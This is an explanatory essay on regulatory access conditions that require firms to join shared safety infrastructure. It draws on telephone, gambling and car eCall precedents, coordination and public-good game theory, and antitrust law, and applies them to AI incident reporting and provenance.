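# Making Permission to Deploy Depend on Joining Shared Safety Infrastructure

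## What does it mean to make deployment depend on shared safety infrastructure?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, keeps a public list of phone companies, the Robocall Mitigation Database. A carrier may take calls directly from another company only if that company is on the list, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). In early September the FCC (2026) removed fourteen companies that had failed to correct their entries, and every other carrier then had two days to start blocking calls from those companies.

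A rule of this kind is an access condition, which lets a product or firm enter a market, radio band, airspace or network only if it meets a stated requirement. Most access conditions apply to each firm separately. A restaurant has to pass its own hygiene inspection, whether or not the restaurant next door passes. The telephone rule differs because it requires a carrier to join something that its competitors have also joined. Shared safety infrastructure here means a technical system whose safety value depends on many competing firms using it, such as a common reporting channel, registry or signal format. Regulators have made permission depend on common systems for cars, aircraft, radio equipment and telephone carriers, and governments could conceivably do the same for the most capable AI models.

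### Safe alone, or safe only together

An AI model's own safeguards are like a car's brakes, which work regardless of what other cars have. An inspector can test the brakes on a single car, and the first buyer gets the full benefit on the first day. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, a rival's carelessness does not affect whether that model refuses, though the person asking may be able to get help from the rival's model instead.

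Car-to-car radio, by contrast, helps a driver only if other cars have it too. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wanted to require new cars to broadcast their speed, heading and braking to nearby cars, so that a driver could be warned about a vehicle hidden behind a corner. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2014), NHTSA argued that the radios would improve safety only once a significant number of vehicles carried them. Early buyers would get no immediate benefit, so no single carmaker would have a reason to go first. Cameras and sensors, which NHTSA called "vehicle-resident" technology in a later notice in the Federal Register (2023), work without relying on other cars. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in that notice, after a competing radio protocol had appeared and the FCC had given more than half of the reserved band to other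 uses. Because the mandate never took effect, the case illustrates the reasoning but provides no evidence on whether a mandate would have delivered the benefits.

Britain has a shared system for online gambling that did come into force. People who want to stop gambling can register with a scheme called GAMSTOP, and every licensed online operator must then turn them away. Bradley, writing for a British law firm, quotes the regulator's explanation that one request replaces separate requests to more than 200 operators. While each extra car with a radio adds a little safety, and even a half-equipped fleet has some value, a single well-known gambling site outside the scheme is enough to undo it for someone determined to bet. The last few firms to join therefore matter a great deal.

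Proposals for AI probably divide in the same way. In incident reporting, firms send structured accounts of failures, misuse or near misses to a body that collects them, and they could still learn something from these if one developer stayed out. A shared list of customers whom developers had caught trying to build weapons would be much less useful if those customers could still use one capable model.

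### Four kinds of permission

A regulator can make joining compulsory only by controlling something the firm needs, which in the cases relevant here takes one of four forms.

- Approval of a design before sale. Type approval is official confirmation that a product design meets the rules, and a manufacturer may not sell units of the design without it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2015/758* (2015), authorities have had to refuse approval since 31 March 2018 to new types of car that do not comply with the rules on eCall, a device that rings the emergency number 112 after a crash.
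- Access to a shared medium, such as an airspace or a radio band. According to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the American aviation regulator may keep aircraft out of certain airspace if they lack ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position.
- Admission to a network, as with the telephone carriers and their database.
- A licence held by a firm. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/49/EU* (2014), a bank in the European Union may not take deposits unless it belongs to an officially recognised scheme that guarantees them.

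Type approval and licensing differ in how long the regulator keeps its power to enforce requirements. The regulator grants type approval once, before sale, and has much less control over a car after someone has bought it. The eCall date also applied only to new types, so manufacturers could keep selling designs that already had approval. Exempting products or firms already on the market in this way, temporarily or permanently, is called grandfathering. A firm's licence lasts as long as the business does, and the regulator can attach licence conditions to it. These are duties, and if the firm breaches one, the regulator can suspend or withdraw its permission.

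eCall is a borderline member of the family, incidentally. One equipped car can summon an ambulance whether or not the next car has the device. What the manufacturers share is the way of reaching the emergency services, and call centres could hardly prepare for a different format from every brand.

### The parts of a scheme

Any such scheme has four parts: the permission, the technical standard firms must meet, whoever runs the shared system, and whoever refuses firms that haven't joined it. British gambling has all four on a small scale.

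The permission is the operator's licence. The Gambling Commission's *Remote multi-operator SR code* requires most online licensees to take part in the national self-exclusion scheme, which GAMSTOP runs. A breach can lead to suspension, loss of the licence, a financial penalty or prosecution. The standard is technical integration, meaning that the operator has to connect its site to GAMSTOP and refuse anyone who has registered. The Gambling Commission, as the regulator, withdraws permission itself by suspending licences.

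The Gambling Commission has acted quickly against firms that failed to join GAMSTOP. Its *Two operators licences suspended for failure to participate in GAMSTOP* (2020) records that it told operators in January 2020 to connect by 31 March, and that by 3 April it had suspended two that missed the deadline. One had connected and regained its licence by the time of the announcement, and the other regained its licence on 7 April. The Commission's *Gambling business suspended for failure to participate in GAMSTOP* (2022) reports that a third firm was suspended on 3 November and reinstated on 8 November. Customers could still withdraw their money in the meantime. All three firms complied within about a week of suspension, which suggests that joining was much less of a burden than staying closed. These cases reveal little about what would happen if much of the public relied on the firm outside the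 scheme and the regulator hesitated to close it.

In the telephone case, the other carriers refuse to deal with the excluded company. A refusal duty is a legal duty on other firms not to serve, carry or connect anyone who has not met the access condition. It is attractive because the regulator needs power only over the firms that the excluded company must deal with, and not over the excluded company itself, which may be abroad. The method also seems to work on a large scale, since the FCC counts more than 1,400 companies removed since January 2025, as Keith reported in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (2026).

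A technical standard can specify either the result or the technology. A performance requirement states what a system must achieve and leaves the technology open. Regulators generally prefer this approach, because a government that picks a technology may pick the wrong one. But in a shared system, rivals' equipment has to exchange messages, which limits how much can stay open. NHTSA faced this problem with car-to-car radio. It asked the public whether to choose a particular communications standard or to require only the capability and let the industry choose, and noted that a presidential order directs agencies towards performance-based standards wherever possible. Its 2017 notice in the Federal Register proposed a compromise in which the agency based all its technical requirements on one radio technology but let carmakers use another if it could communicate with the first.

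The state does not have to run the system itself. A regulator can approve a private body, called a certified operator, to run part of the shared infrastructure. The EU's directive on deposit guarantees comes close to this model, since it allows member states to officially recognise contractual guarantee schemes that meet its terms.

### What there is to deploy

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead define the term by danger, as a highly capable foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They say "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to begin before anyone knows what a new model can do. Their definition excludes specialised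 systems, even dangerous ones such as a model built to find toxic molecules. As a rough first test, they suggest looking at models trained with more than some very large amount of computing power, but they concede that their definition is too imprecise for a regulation. This is a problem for any access condition, because a regulator has to be able to tell developers which of them the rule covers before it can keep anyone out.

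Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes three stages in making such a model: acquiring the hardware, training and deployment. At the start of training, the model consists of random numbers, called parameters or weights. Training on enormous quantities of data adjusts these numbers until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. The finished weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

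With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on computers that it owns or rents. Customers use the model through a chatbot or through an API, an interface by which other companies' programs send requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore see what people ask for, change the safeguards overnight, and close an account. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters people can download and run without the developer's involvement. Smith's example is Meta's Llama family, which anyone can download and modify. (Anderljung and colleagues call this "open-source" release, and use the phrase even where a licence restricts what people may do with the model. "Open-weight" is the safer term, since a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data to itself.)

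A developer that hosts its model can connect it to a common monitoring system and keep it connected, and a regulator can check periodically that it has done so. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot see what happens on other people's machines, and whoever runs the model can remove any reporting software that came with it. A condition on an open-weight model would therefore have to apply before publication, or apply to someone other than the developer, such as the website that distributes the files.

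A company's staff may also use a model internally before its release, or without any release at all. A regulator that controls only entry to the market cannot stop this by refusing permission, because the company isn't offering the model to anyone outside. Smith argues that rules confined to deployment would miss earlier risks, such as a foreign state stealing a model from a badly secured computing cluster soon after training. One remedy in his article is a separate licence for each stage. Microsoft would need one for its data centres, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer the model to customers. Another remedy is a single deployment licence with conditions on how the developer trained the model. The single licence is simpler, but a company that never meant to release its model would not have to apply for it.

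### Other ways to press a firm

Several more familiar instruments resemble an access condition but have different effects. A fine, for example, leaves the firm in business, and a rich firm can pay it and carry on as before. Fines and access conditions often go together, as in the British gambling code, and a heavy enough fine may have much the same effect on a small operator as exclusion.

Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it has happened. According to Smith, people support licensing frontier AI partly because they worry that some harms would be too severe to deal with only afterwards. Liability is also harder to apply to shared systems. A firm that stays out of a common register mainly weakens the protection that everyone else's membership provides, and a victim would have trouble proving in court that one company's absence caused the injury.

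Procurement rules let a government refuse to buy from firms outside a scheme. This can put strong pressure on a company that depends on public contracts, but other companies can give up the sales. A company that abandons a voluntary commitment damages only its reputation. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought that voluntary certification might help somewhat but would probably fall short without government backing. They discussed two stronger options: an authority with power to find and punish breaches, and a licence for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them.

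A licence for frontier AI would still not be an access condition of the kind used for telephones. The conditions in Smith's article are information security, testing for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring after release, and a developer could meet nearly all of them without any other developer taking part. The same is true of a power to block unsafe models, which US Senate negotiators had put into a draft bill by September 2026, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A government using that power judges one model at a time, which is closer to testing a car's brakes than to requiring developers to join a shared system.

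The proposal would make permission to release a frontier AI model depend on joining a system that rival developers also use. The two main candidates are common monitoring, which includes incident reporting, and a shared system for provenance data, meaning information attached to or embedded in content that shows where it came from and whether AI produced it. The questions are whether a government could require developers to join either system before releasing a model, and who could refuse permission to a developer that stayed out.

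## Why would competitors not adopt shared safety systems on their own?

A government may have to force firms to join a shared safety system even when the system would leave every firm in the industry better off. Economists offer two explanations, which call for different remedies. Firms may hold back only because they doubt that their rivals will join, in which case a believable deadline may be enough to persuade them all to join. Or each firm may prefer to stay out while its rivals bear the cost, in which case the regulator has to keep enforcing the rule for as long as it wants the system to work.

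### Five firms and two games

Suppose that five identical firms are each deciding whether to join a common system. (The figures are invented, but they could stand for millions of dollars a year.)

In the coordination game, joining costs a firm 10 and brings it 4 for every other firm that joins. A firm therefore loses 2 if two others join and gains 2 if three others do. If all five firms join, each gains 6 and none wants to leave. But if no firm has joined, none wants to go first, because a lone adopter pays 10 and gets nothing. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no firm can do better by changing only its own decision.

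The firms can get stuck with none of them joining, even when every one of them wants the system. A firm that gives each rival a 60 per cent chance of joining expects benefits of 9.6, which doesn't cover the cost of 10. For joining to be worthwhile, each firm has to be more than 62.5 per cent confident that each of its rivals will join.

In the public-good game, each firm that joins pays 10 and gives 4 to each of the five firms, including itself and any that stayed out. If all five join, each receives 20, pays 10 and ends up 10 better off than if none had. But a firm that stays out while the other four join receives 16 and pays nothing. Whatever its rivals do, joining costs a firm 10 and returns only 4 to it, so it is always 6 better off staying out. All five firms face the same incentive, so none of them joins.

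| Other firms that have joined | Coordination game: join | Coordination game: stay out | Public-good game: join | Public-good game: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 16 |

In the coordination game, announcing a deadline mainly changes what firms expect of each other. Once all five have joined, they would stay even if the regulator stopped checking. In the public-good game, a firm would gain 6 a year by quietly leaving the day after the deadline, so the expected penalty has to stay above 6. If the regulator catches only half of the firms that leave, the fine has to be more than 12. Losing permission to sell would usually cost a firm far more than that, which is one advantage of an access condition. But the regulator still has to find out which firms have stopped contributing.

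Real systems mix the two games, and their designers have some control over the mixture. Incident reporting looks mostly like a public good, because a developer that reports a failure bears the embarrassment while its rivals learn from the mistake. But if only firms that contribute reports may read them, the public-good game becomes a coordination game. An outsider then gets 0 however many others have joined, and a firm gains by joining once two others have (12 in benefits, less the cost of 10). This works only for benefits that members can keep to themselves. If the reports help prevent an attack, firms outside the scheme benefit too. A reluctant member can also join and file useless reports.

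### What the economic models assume

The theory behind the coordination game comes largely from work on consumer technology. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied products that become more useful to each buyer as more people use them. In their single-period model, consumers buy according to how large they expect each network to become, and firms compete over how much to produce. The firms can differ, and one with a large network or a strong reputation may resist making its product compatible with its rivals' even when society would gain from compatibility. The five-firm example assumes identical firms, so it probably understates how hard it is to get a market leader to join.

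Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, brought in time. They assumed that many people already use an old technology and that any move to a new one has to be gradual. The first people to switch then bear most of the temporary cost of being incompatible with everyone else, so a worthwhile change may never get going. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. They also found that the opposite could happen, because new users may adopt a new standard without counting the loss to the existing users they leave stranded. Slow adoption is therefore not always a sign that a government should step in. In their survey of the field, Farrell and Klemperer list other ways for coordination to break down, including "splintering" between rival standards and plain waiting to see what others do. (Europe's eCall, too, went through a voluntary phase that failed.)

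One firm's carelessness about security can also make another firm's precautions less worthwhile. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models this with airlines. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. If losing a plane costs 1,000, an airline might run a 10 per cent risk by not screening its own bags and a separate 20 per cent risk from an unscreened partner. Its own screening is then worth 100 if the partner screens, but only 80 if the partner doesn't, because the plane would be lost anyway one time in five. This result assumes that an airline can lose the plane only once.

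These numbers produce either game, depending on what screening costs. If it costs 90, each airline screens only if the other does, which is the coordination game. If it costs 150, neither airline screens whatever the other does, even though both would rather pay 150 than face an expected loss of 280. For identical firms, Kunreuther and Heal found two equilibria, everyone protected or nobody, over a wide range of costs and risks. They also found that in some situations the incentive to invest falls towards zero as the number of unprotected firms rises. Similarly, an AI developer might see less value in its own precautions if careless rivals are likely to cause a disaster that shuts down the whole industry anyway.

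A regulator might not need to require every firm to join. Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security: A General Model* shows when a group of firms can tip the rest from the bad equilibrium to the good one, and describes the smallest group that can do so. In the five-firm coordination game, that group has three members. Once three firms have committed, the fourth gains 2 by joining even if the fifth stays out, and the fifth then gains 6 by joining. In the public-good game, no such group exists, because the fifth firm has no reason to join even when the other four have committed.

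Some economists doubt that these problems are as common as the models suggest. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. The five firms could sign an agreement that takes effect only when four of them have signed, so none would risk adopting alone. A contract that required all five signatures could in principle solve the public-good game as well. But a firm might refuse to sign, expecting the other four to go ahead without it. They might well do so, since they would still gain 6 each, and the firm that refused would gain 16. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in an earlier version of *Interdependent Security*, named industry associations, regulation and taxation as ways to get firms to adopt security measures. Associations of competitors, however, have to worry about competition law.

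### Why willing firms may not be free to agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning that they refuse to hear any justification. If five developers agreed that none would release a model until all had connected to a common monitor, a court could well consider that a limit on output.

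Arguing that an agreement improves safety might not help, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on third parties. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider that finding out whether he is right could take years of litigation, and that losing could mean paying three times the plaintiffs' losses.

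The firms' legal risk depends on how the agreement is designed. Felstead considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor are harder to defend, and a formal pact between the companies is riskiest. Commitments, verification and penalties for defectors would be the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Firms might manage without them in a coordination game, but they can hardly do without any of the three in a public-good game.

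Private firms also take a legal risk when they shut out a rival. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas*, a 1961 Supreme Court case, a trade association tested gas burners and gave approved ones a seal. Gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for burners without it. A manufacturer complained that its competitors had influenced the tests, and the Court allowed it to sue under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The utilities' boycott worked much like the refusals that the FCC requires of telephone carriers, except that no law required it.

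Four subscribers to AI services filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down development, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that the companies need not wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs treat this exchange as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They have yet to prove any agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers one more reason to keep engineers from talking to engineers at other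 firms.

Sharing information carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates, though how much less is unclear. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, proposed that the law presume an exchange lawful if the information is historical, aggregated and of no strategic value. A channel for anonymous accounts of old incidents would probably qualify, but a live warning about a flaw in a rival's unreleased model would not, even though such a warning is often more useful.

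The two US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) had asked them to include a safe harbour for AI safety. Firms can still ask either agency for an opinion on a plan, or notify it of a formal joint venture. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that opinions often take months and that formal ventures are poorly suited to fast research. A 2004 statute also requires courts to judge standards bodies under the rule of reason and limits damages against bodies that notify the agencies, but it does not protect the participating firms. Miller, a practising lawyer, thinks in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that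 developers have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

AI developers have cited antitrust concerns as a reason to limit their cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has helped its members share information about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had discussed how to identify distillation campaigns but not how to counter them, because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security. Companies have some reason to exaggerate a legal obstacle that excuses inaction. But in 2014 the antitrust agencies found that companies were similarly hesitant to share information about cyberattacks, and announced that antitrust law should not prevent it. Congress still thought it necessary to pass an explicit legal protection the following year.

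A bill that two senators and two representatives introduced in July 2026 would copy that approach for AI. It would protect information sharing, and even coordinated delays to a release, if the companies could prove that they acted in good faith and only to address listed risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before a coordinated delay. The account of the bill in Just Security was written by people who advised its sponsors and support it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many of them wanted official guidance. Both measures would help firms that are willing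 to cooperate, but neither would bring in a firm that prefers to stay out.

European law is a little clearer about technical standards. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, with an exception for those whose benefits meet strict conditions. Under the European Commission's guidelines, revised in 2023, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, firms can obtain access on fair terms, and compliance is voluntary. Developers could probably agree on a voluntary format for incident reports, but an agreement requiring them to use it would fall outside this safe harbour and need its own assessment. The guidelines weren't written with AI safety in mind. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's antitrust chief presented competition as a way to reduce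 AI risk at a meeting in September 2026.

A legal mandate would remove most of these difficulties. Felstead notes that firms obeying a binding statute are not conspiring, although he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Even the subscribers suing the four developers say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But a mandate would protect only the conduct it covered. If the law only told developers to agree on a system among themselves, they could still use the meetings to fix prices or release dates.

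### What a mandate can get wrong

A government may choose the wrong standard, or choose it too early. Firms left alone can wait and learn, but a deadline removes that option. The risk seems especially serious in AI, where a reporting format designed for chatbots might fit poorly with agents that work unattended for days. Economists usually recommend a performance requirement and a date for reviewing the rule. Converters, which translate between incompatible systems, can also help. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) treats them as one of four ways to make products work together. Yet a performance requirement can leave only part of a shared system's design open, and translation can lose information. A review date also gives firms that expect the rule to lapse a reason to put off joining.

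Once a standard is compulsory, anyone who owns a patent on part of it can charge more. Suppose a patented method is worth 1 more than the next best alternative, and switching to the alternative would cost 8 once firms have built their systems. The owner could charge up to 1 before they build and up to 9 afterwards. Standards bodies try to prevent this by asking members to disclose relevant patents and license them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. But courts have spent years arguing over what is reasonable, and patent owners who aren't members have made no such promise. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole proposed that owners commit to a maximum price before the body chooses a standard, while they still face competition, but few bodies require this. For AI, the problem is probably greater in marking content than in reporting incidents, since there is little in a report form to patent.

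Firms can also capture the body that writes the standard. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, feared competition from plastic. The National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. The steel companies signed up new members and sent them to the annual meeting to vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic producer sued one of the steel companies, Allied Tube, and won in the Supreme Court in 1988. The usual remedies are balanced voting rules, seats for outsiders, and a regulator that makes the final decision. These remedies help less where a few companies employ most of the people who understand the technology, as in frontier AI. A regulator that depends on those people for advice may adopt their views.

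A large firm can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its smaller competitors' costs by more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. If connecting to a common monitor costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with 100 million customers pays 10 cents per customer, while one with a million customers pays $10.

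American officials already suspect AI companies of trying this. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry" (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed the request as a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, but a rule can both benefit incumbents and improve safety, so a company's motive for supporting it doesn't settle whether the rule is good.

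Exempting small firms can undermine a shared system. If the regulator exempts two of the five firms in the coordination game and they stay out, the remaining three each pay 10 and receive 8. The mandate then makes every member worse off, and they will lobby against it. Paying part of the small firms' costs keeps all five in, so some form of cost relief for small AI developers is more attractive than exempting them. If large developers fund that relief, they will probably expect a say in how the system works.

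## How does vehicle type approval put carmakers on a common system?

From 2003, the European Union tried, with little success, to get carmakers and emergency services to adopt automatic emergency calls voluntarily. In 2015 it required the equipment for type approval, so manufacturers could not sell newly designed cars without it. Tens of millions of vehicles now carry compatible devices. But researchers have found little direct evidence that the devices save lives, and many of the devices will stop working long before the cars wear out.

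### From the application to the number plate

A carmaker that wants to sell a new hatchback applies to an approval authority, the government body that decides whether a design meets the rules. The application describes the vehicle type, which covers every car built to the same essential design. A technical service, a testing organisation that works for the authority, examines the documents and tests sample cars. For an eCall device, the tests include a full-scale impact followed by a check of the audio equipment. The authority approves the type only if it passes.

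The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity with each car it builds, declaring that the car matches the approved type. A buyer cannot register a new car without a valid certificate, and cannot legally drive an unregistered car on public roads. The registration office doesn't have to test anything, so the state can refuse a car with little effort, and a manufacturer can't easily get around the refusal.

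A government can therefore keep a car off the road in two ways. It can refuse to approve new types, which leaves older designs on sale, or it can stop accepting the certificates of cars that don't comply, which takes older designs off sale too. The EU chose the first method for eCall in 2018 and has used the second for later rules.

Manufacturers don't have to repeat the approval process in every country. Approval by one EU member state counts in all of them, and under a 1958 United Nations agreement, participating countries accept each other's approvals under any UN vehicle regulation they both apply. (The United States is outside the agreement and lets manufacturers certify their own cars.) Because one set of tests gives access to dozens of markets, a carmaker has a strong reason to meet the common rules. But it can also apply to whichever authority it expects to be most lenient.

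UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers cyber security in cars, addresses this by requiring each authority to upload its assessment methods to a shared database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval using them. Other authorities can comment, and a UN working party settles disagreements by agreeing on a common interpretation.

### How eCall became compulsory

When sensors in the car detect a severe crash, the eCall device dials 112 over a public mobile network. It sends a minimum set of data, including the vehicle's identity, its location and the time of the alert, and opens a voice line to the people inside. Anyone in the car can also start a call by pressing a button. Every manufacturer uses the same message format, so a call centre in Portugal can read an alert from a Swedish car.

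The European Parliament and Council barred the device from tracking the car constantly, storing more than its last three locations, or sending anything beyond the standard data. Carmakers could offer a private emergency service alongside eCall, but the public system had to take over whenever the private one failed.

The European Parliament and Council gave the lack of voluntary progress as a reason for the 2015 rule. The coordination game would predict roughly this outcome, because a device is useful only if the call centre can read its messages, and a call centre has little reason to buy new equipment until many cars can send such messages.

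The EU dealt with this by requiring member states to equip their call centres first, at least six months before the rule for cars took effect and no later than 1 October 2017. Carmakers could then count on someone being able to receive the calls. The European Commission had originally wanted the rule for cars to start in October 2015, according to *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025) by EENA, an emergency services association. But negotiations took almost two years, and the final date was 31 March 2018.

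Even then, the rule grandfathered older designs and exempted vehicles produced in small series altogether. These exemptions spared carmakers the cost of redesigning models they would soon replace, but slowed the spread of the system. CEPT, the association of European postal and telecommunications authorities, cited an estimate that around 3 million equipped vehicles had been sold by the end of March 2020, when Europe had about 300 million vehicles on its roads.

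Later figures are patchy. *Mogelijk gevolg van uitfasering 2G/3G-netwerken voor de effectiviteit van eCall* (de Winkel, 2025), a study for the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, used Swedish data because the Netherlands had none. De Winkel calculated that the share of Swedish cars and light vans with eCall rose only from 7.3 per cent in 2018 to 13.3 per cent in 2023. In Britain, which kept the EU rule, more than 99.5 per cent of new cars sold now have the device, according to *Spoiler Alert* (Reed, 2025), a review for the RAC Foundation. The mandate eventually got nearly all manufacturers onto the same system, but new cars take many years to replace old ones.

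### Many calls, few emergencies

European call centres received 421,000 eCalls in 2021 and 658,000 in 2023, according to EENA. In the 15 countries that reported both total calls and real emergencies for 2024, only 53,682 of 356,746 calls, or about 15 per cent, concerned real emergencies. The share was 1.7 per cent in Portugal, which had 15,626 calls, and 100 per cent in Malta, which had 18.

Some drivers press the button by mistake, and some car dealers press it to show customers how it works. Reed also blames badly designed controls and system faults. The manufacturer bears little of the burden of a false alarm, because the call centre has to answer it. The rules required the manual trigger to be hard to press by accident, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent false alarms.

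False alarms can also remove much of the benefit of real calls, because some centres send help only after confirming an accident. But eCall is most valuable when the driver is unconscious and nobody else has seen the crash, so there may be no one to confirm it. Centres also have trouble ringing cars back, because many eCall devices use international numbers that mobile networks block. Testing the car more thoroughly would not solve that problem, since the fault is in the phone network.

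### The missing evidence on deaths

When the EU introduced eCall, official statements suggested that it could prevent up to 4 per cent of road deaths, or about 2,500 a year. De Winkel traced these figures to a 1990s project that had estimated how much faster help might arrive. He found no evaluation of eCall's effects in practice.

The forecast of 2,500 lives saved looks far too high today, even on generous assumptions. That would be 4 per cent of 62,500 deaths, but the EU now has roughly 20,000 road deaths a year. Preventing 4 per cent of those would save about 800 lives, and only if every car had a working device.

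De Winkel made his own estimate from investigations of fatal crashes on Dutch national roads between 2016 and 2022. Each year, the investigators had recorded how many deaths eCall might have prevented. In 2022, it was three out of 73. De Winkel assumed the same proportion for the 239 deaths on other fast roads, which brought that year's total to almost 13. Over the seven years, the deaths eCall might have prevented averaged 2.3 per cent of all Dutch road deaths.

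He estimated the benefit so far by multiplying this potential by the share of driving done in cars with eCall. The result for 2024 was about three deaths prevented in the Netherlands, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.6 to 5.6. This interval reflects only year-to-year variation in the crash findings, not the possibility that the investigators were too optimistic about what an earlier call would have achieved.

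*Future road safety risks of 2G/3G eCall systems* (Andersson, 2024) compared 789 Swedish accidents in which an automatic call alerted the emergency services with almost 28,000 others from 2022 and 2023. Help took an average of 14.0 minutes to arrive after an automatic call and 11.9 minutes after a conventional one. The fatality rate was 1.8 per cent with automatic calls and 1.3 per cent with conventional ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Andersson also found no advantage for automatic calls in the seven most sparsely populated counties, where eCall should be most useful.

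This evidence has two weaknesses. Andersson measured response time from when the call came in, so his figures leave out any minutes that eCall saved by placing the call sooner. Crashes that trigger an automatic call may also be worse than average, which would raise their death rate even if the device helped. A fair test would compare similar crashes in cars with and without eCall. That is difficult in the Netherlands, where the organisation that handles emergency calls deletes its records after two months and other bodies hold the medical outcomes.

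The 2015 regulation required the Commission to report on eCall's achievements by March 2021, yet in 2024 Andersson could find no systematic follow-up. EENA considers it proven that eCall can save lives, but the figures it gives are counts of calls. eCall seems likely to save some lives, but unlikely to save close to 2,500 a year.

### Cars that outlast their networks

The original eCall devices use 2G and 3G mobile networks, which hold a line open for each call (circuit switching). European operators plan to close these networks between 2025 and 2030 and use the capacity for 4G and 5G, which send speech and data in packets. The old devices cannot use the new networks. The average Dutch car is about 12 years old, so many cars sold in the early 2020s will still be on the road long after their eCall device has lost its connection.

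About 64 million vehicles could lose eCall if operators close their 2G and 3G networks without coordination, according to a study by the consultancy LS Telcom that the Commission summarised in *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down* (2026). The Commission's Joint Research Centre separately estimated that around 66.8 million cars will have the old devices at the end of 2027, as 3G4G Blog (2026) reported. Baldini, Brahmi and Carabin (2026) examined possible remedies, including software upgrades and add-on devices. LS Telcom doesn't expect add-on devices before 2030, and recommends that each country keep at least one old network running until then.

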